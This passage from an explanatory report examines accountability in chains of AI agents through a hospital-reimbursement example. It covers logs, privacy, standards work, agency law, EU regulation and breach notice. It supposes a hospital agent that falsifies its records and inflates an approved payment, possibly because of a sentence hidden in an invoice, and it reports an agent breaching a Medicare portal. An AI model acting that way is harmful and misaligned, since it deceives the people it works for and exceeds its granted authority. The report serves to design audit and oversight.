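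A record of human approval is weaker evidence if frequent prompts had worn the person down, as NIST warns.

### Signatures and append-only logs

A dishonest hospital agent that received a limit of EUR 120 would record that it received EUR 9,000, contradicting the record from the patient's agent. The keyed hash in the experiment could not settle the dispute, but a signature from the patient's agent on the original terms could.

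Such a signature provides non-repudiation, meaning a party cannot credibly deny what it did or authorised. However, the signature shows only which key was used, so the key's owner may still argue that it was stolen. The hospital's agent can also sign a false record.

Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the service that keeps the records from the agent whose actions it records. The tools and services that carry out an action also keep their own records, based on the request they received rather than the agent's description of it. For example, if a hospital record showed a request for EUR 120 but the insurer received one for EUR 9,000, the insurer's record would contradict the hospital's.

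Someone could still delete or rewrite a record later. An append-only log makes this detectable. In a simple version, each entry *r*ᵢ gets a hash that includes the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Changing one entry changes every later hash. The log's operator could recompute them all, but the new hashes would no longer match one that the insurer had saved earlier. Larger logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that an entry is present takes only about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 20 for a million.

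An operator could also keep two versions of its records and show one to the hospital and the other to the insurer. To detect this, the hospital and insurer need to compare what they have seen, or register important records with several independent logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a "transparency log" that issues a receipt for each registered record. The receipt proves that the record existed when it was registered and has not changed since, but not that it was true. Separate evidence, called attestation, can show which software was running and how it was configured.

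The proposal cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if every party that keeps records colludes. It is also meant for investigation after the event, so even a perfect log would not have stopped the payment.

### Traceability against privacy

Better records also reveal more about the patient. The interaction record may contain the whole conversation about the injury, and the task identifier lets anyone who sees several parts of the chain connect them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares knowing only that a traveller visited airline websites with knowing that they asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and allows them to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No company in the transaction needs to know all of that.

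Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections:

- The log stores only a hash of a conversation, and the content stays elsewhere under access controls.
- Each service gets a different identifier for the same task, if it doesn't need to match its records with other services.
- The sender encrypts identifiers or content so that only a chosen auditor can read them.
- At the border of an organisation, a meaningless code replaces the names of earlier participants, and only the originating side can translate it back.

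A plain hash may not hide much when there are few possible values. A computer can hash all 900,000 possible amounts from EUR 0.01 to EUR 9,000 almost instantly and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this. It also makes deletion easier, because once the hospital has erased both the content and the random number, the remaining hash is practically useless. The log still shows that something happened at a certain time.

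If only the hospital can translate the code it uses at a border, an insurer that suspects the hospital must rely on it for the translation. For payments, it would probably be better to encrypt the chain so that an independent auditor could open it in a dispute. Flanagan also points out that proving an agent's authority does not always require identifying the person who granted it. For example, an insurer has to know whose policy it is paying under, but the company hosting its software does not.

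### Work at the IETF and NIST

These records have no agreed standard yet. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. The plan was to define a common record format and to extend web requests, and possibly OAuth tokens, to carry the task's identifiers. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

AUDIT had a "Birds of a Feather" session at IETF 127 in San Francisco, held from 14 to 20 November 2026. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes such a session as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, three use cases and a draft charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still a proposal from two individuals, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

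According to Flanagan, participants in another session at the meeting discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If the hospital runs 50 copies of its agent and an attacker has taken over one, the hospital cannot tell which copy from a log that records only the software.

Older systems are another gap. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the AUDIT proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use browser cookies, fixed keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. These hops may carry no information about earlier delegations, which would make the records on either side hard to connect.

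NIST is approaching the problem through guidance. The questions in its February concept paper include how agents can log actions and intent in a tamper-proof way (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The aim is to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permission (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*).

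NIST drew on the public comments for a series of posts. The first, published on 27 August, covered poor existing practices such as shared credentials. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and covered design principles. NIST also plans an online collection of resources and formal publications, mostly building on existing standards.

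### Agency law and software agents

Records can show who did what, but the law determines whether the patient, the hospital or the insurer has to pay. Words such as "agent" and "delegation" have different meanings in law and software. A software grant mostly passes on a right to act, while delegation in contract law passes on a duty. *Overlaying Governance* models its delegations on contract law, in which the delegate performs the delegator's duty for an obligee, the party entitled to the performance. In US contract law, the delegator normally remains liable if the delegate fails to perform, unless the obligee releases the delegator.

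The law of agency governs when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- An agent has *actual authority* for an act if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act.
- An agent has *apparent authority* if a third party reasonably believes that it has authority, and this belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

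Under the *Restatement*, an agent must be a person, which includes companies. The agent must consent to act for the principal and owes the principal duties such as loyalty. The commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. It describes the law as of 2006, so courts could still develop it. But treating an AI program as a legal agent would not by itself give the insurer anyone new to collect from, because the program has no money.

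Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid just because software (an "electronic agent") helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that a chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answers, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

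A legal subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of its work for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the company that runs the patient's AI agent has agreed to pursue the claim on the patient's behalf, and hires a claims firm to do part of the work. The firm is probably a subagent, and the company is responsible to the patient for the firm's mistakes. If the patient hires the firm directly, the company is generally not responsible for the firm's conduct.

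The hospital's billing helper is a sub-agent in the software sense, but legally it is one of the hospital's tools, so the hospital is responsible for it. A delegation chain with ten programs may contain only three legally responsible parties, and the contracts between those three matter more than the order of the programs.

### Apparent authority and token checks

Apparent authority can bind a principal to more than it granted. A token check should never do this. The difference is easiest to see with a human agent, such as a billing manager at the hospital:

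| Situation | Agency law | Token check |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital tells the insurer that its manager may settle disputes up to EUR 10,000, but privately sets a limit of EUR 5,000. The manager agrees to EUR 9,000. | The hospital may be bound, because the insurer relied on what it was told | Refuse, because the grant allows only EUR 5,000 |
| The hospital ends the manager's authority but does not tell the insurer | Apparent authority can continue while the insurer reasonably believes in it | Refuse once the insurer can see the revocation |
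| The manager exceeds the limit, and the hospital knowingly accepts the result | The hospital has ratified the act, usually with effect from the beginning | The old token stays too narrow, and a new grant covers only later actions |

Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see a principal's private instructions, but a token can show them those instructions. If the manager's grant clearly states a limit of EUR 5,000, the insurer can hardly claim it reasonably believed the limit was EUR 10,000. Readable limits should therefore make disputes over apparent authority rarer, provided no server removes them when it translates the grant for another organisation.

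The rule does not make the patient responsible for the altered grant. The patient approved EUR 120 and did nothing to suggest a higher amount. The hospital's agent led the insurer to believe that EUR 9,000 had been approved, so that belief is not traceable to the patient. The patient could be responsible if they had earlier told the insurer to accept whatever amount the hospital submitted.

Token checks also happen before a payment, when it can still be stopped, while agency law mostly determines who bears the consequences afterwards. An insurer that pays above a visible limit because a court might later enforce the payment would be taking an unnecessary risk.

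### Duties under data-protection law

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed chains of service providers since 2018. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose the insurer hires a company to run its claims agent, and that company sends the text of claims to a model provider. The insurer is the controller, the company is its processor and the model provider is a sub-processor.

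The processor needs the insurer's written authorisation, either specific or general, before it brings in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the insurer about planned changes to its sub-processors so that the insurer can object. In either case, the processor must impose the same data-protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the insurer if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

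Rights and duties therefore behave differently along the chain. If *A*ᵢ is the authority that party *i* receives and *D*ᵢ its data-protection duties, then

*A*ᵢ ⊆ *A*ᵢ₋₁, but *D*ᵢ ⊇ *D*ᵢ₋₁.

The first relation is the narrowing rule. The second simplifies Article 28, because the duties need to match only in substance. A token usually contains only the rights, so a sub-processor could receive a correctly narrowed token without a contract requiring it to delete the data afterwards.

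These rules are hard to follow when an agent discovers a new service and starts using it within seconds. If the service would process personal data for the insurer, the insurer must have a chance to object first. The simplest solution is a list of approved services, with an enforcement point that blocks all others. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, advised controllers to keep the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. A delegation record could help keep that information accurate.

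The hospital and the insurer each use the patient's data for their own purposes, so each is likely to be a separate controller with its own duties. Article 28 therefore probably does not apply between them. Neither organisation becomes the other's processor just because the hospital's agent is called "upstream" of the insurer's.

### EU rules for AI and finance

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties for "high-risk" systems to the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems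 must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

The reimbursement agent may fall outside these rules. The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for health insurance as high-risk, but a private insurer's agent that only pays claims does neither. The rules are more likely to cover an agent that decides benefits on behalf of a public authority.

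Not all of the Act applies yet. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose AI models have had to give documentation to companies that build on their models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An insurer therefore cannot rely on the original date to tell whether these duties apply today.

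The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. A firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations. A further regulation, in force since July 2025, covers subcontractors that support critical or important functions, which for an insurer could include paying claims. The contract must specify which services the provider may subcontract and make the provider answerable for them. The provider must announce material changes in advance, and the insurer can end the contract if it objects and the provider goes ahead anyway.

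An earlier draft would also have required financial firms to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors. The Commission removed this requirement because it went beyond what DORA allowed. The insurer may therefore depend on its direct provider for information about companies further down the chain. DORA also does not cover the insurer's dealings with the hospital, because the hospital is not one of its technology providers.

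### Who pays for the EUR 9,000

Suppose the real bill was EUR 112.40, so the insurer has paid EUR 8,887.60 too much. A European court would apply national law and not the US *Restatement*, but many of the rules are similar. The *Principles of European Contract Law*, a non-binding set of common rules, also recognise apparent authority and make a person who acts without authority liable to the third party. If the records prove that the hospital's agent changed the limit, the likely result is this:

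| Party | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Not responsible for the alteration, but has to return the excess if it reached their account | The patient knew about the false claim and accepted it |
| Company that runs the patient's agent | Not responsible, because it sent a limit of EUR 120 | It sent the wrong amount or handled the shared key carelessly |
| Hospital | Owes the insurer whatever the insurer cannot recover from the patient | An outsider had stolen its keys despite reasonable security |
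| Insurer | Bears the loss until it recovers the money | It ignored a warning or skipped a check required by contract, and may have to bear part of the loss |
| The hospital's software supplier | May owe the hospital compensation under their contract | The contract limits or excludes liability |

If the hospital's agent also changed the beneficiary, the patient has nothing to return and the dispute is mainly between the insurer and the hospital. The insurer's position would be much the same whether the agent followed a dishonest employee's instructions or a sentence hidden in an invoice, because the hospital chose to use the agent either way. The cause would matter more in a dispute between the hospital and its supplier.

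Without good records, the hospital could blame the company that runs the patient's agent, which also had the shared key. The insurer would then have to prove which of them made the change. A signature from the patient's agent, recorded in an independent log before the claim went out, would probably decide the case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not fill the gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not an insurer for an overpayment. The three organisations could settle much of this in advance by agreeing who bears the loss from an altered grant, how long each keeps its records and how quickly each must report a problem.

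### The cost of late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. For at least two months, the government therefore could not check for other damage or decide for itself whether to warn anyone. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

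The same two-month delay could be expensive in the reimbursement example. If the hospital learned that its agent was altering one claim a day and kept quiet, the insurer would make about 60 more wrong payments. Some of the evidence might also be gone, because an insurer that keeps detailed logs for 30 days would have deleted the earliest ones. The AI Act's high-risk rules require automatically generated logs to be kept for at least six months, which would be long enough here.

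Legal deadlines are much shorter than two months, but delays can add up along a chain. Under the GDPR, a controller generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. According to the European Data Protection Board, the controller's 72 hours normally start when the processor informs it. If three processors in a chain each take two days to report a breach, the controller's 72 hours start six days after the first processor noticed it. Financial firms must send a first report of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and they also depend on their suppliers to tell them.

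A contract could require each party to pass on a breach warning within a few hours, or require the party that discovers the breach to notify everyone in the chain directly. The second option needs a record of who is in the chain, but the privacy protections described above may hide that information. In that case, an independent auditor who can read the full chain could pass on the warning. None of these warnings would reach an organisation outside the chain whose system an agent has broken into, because that organisation has no contract with anyone involved. The company that runs the agent would have to contact it directly.
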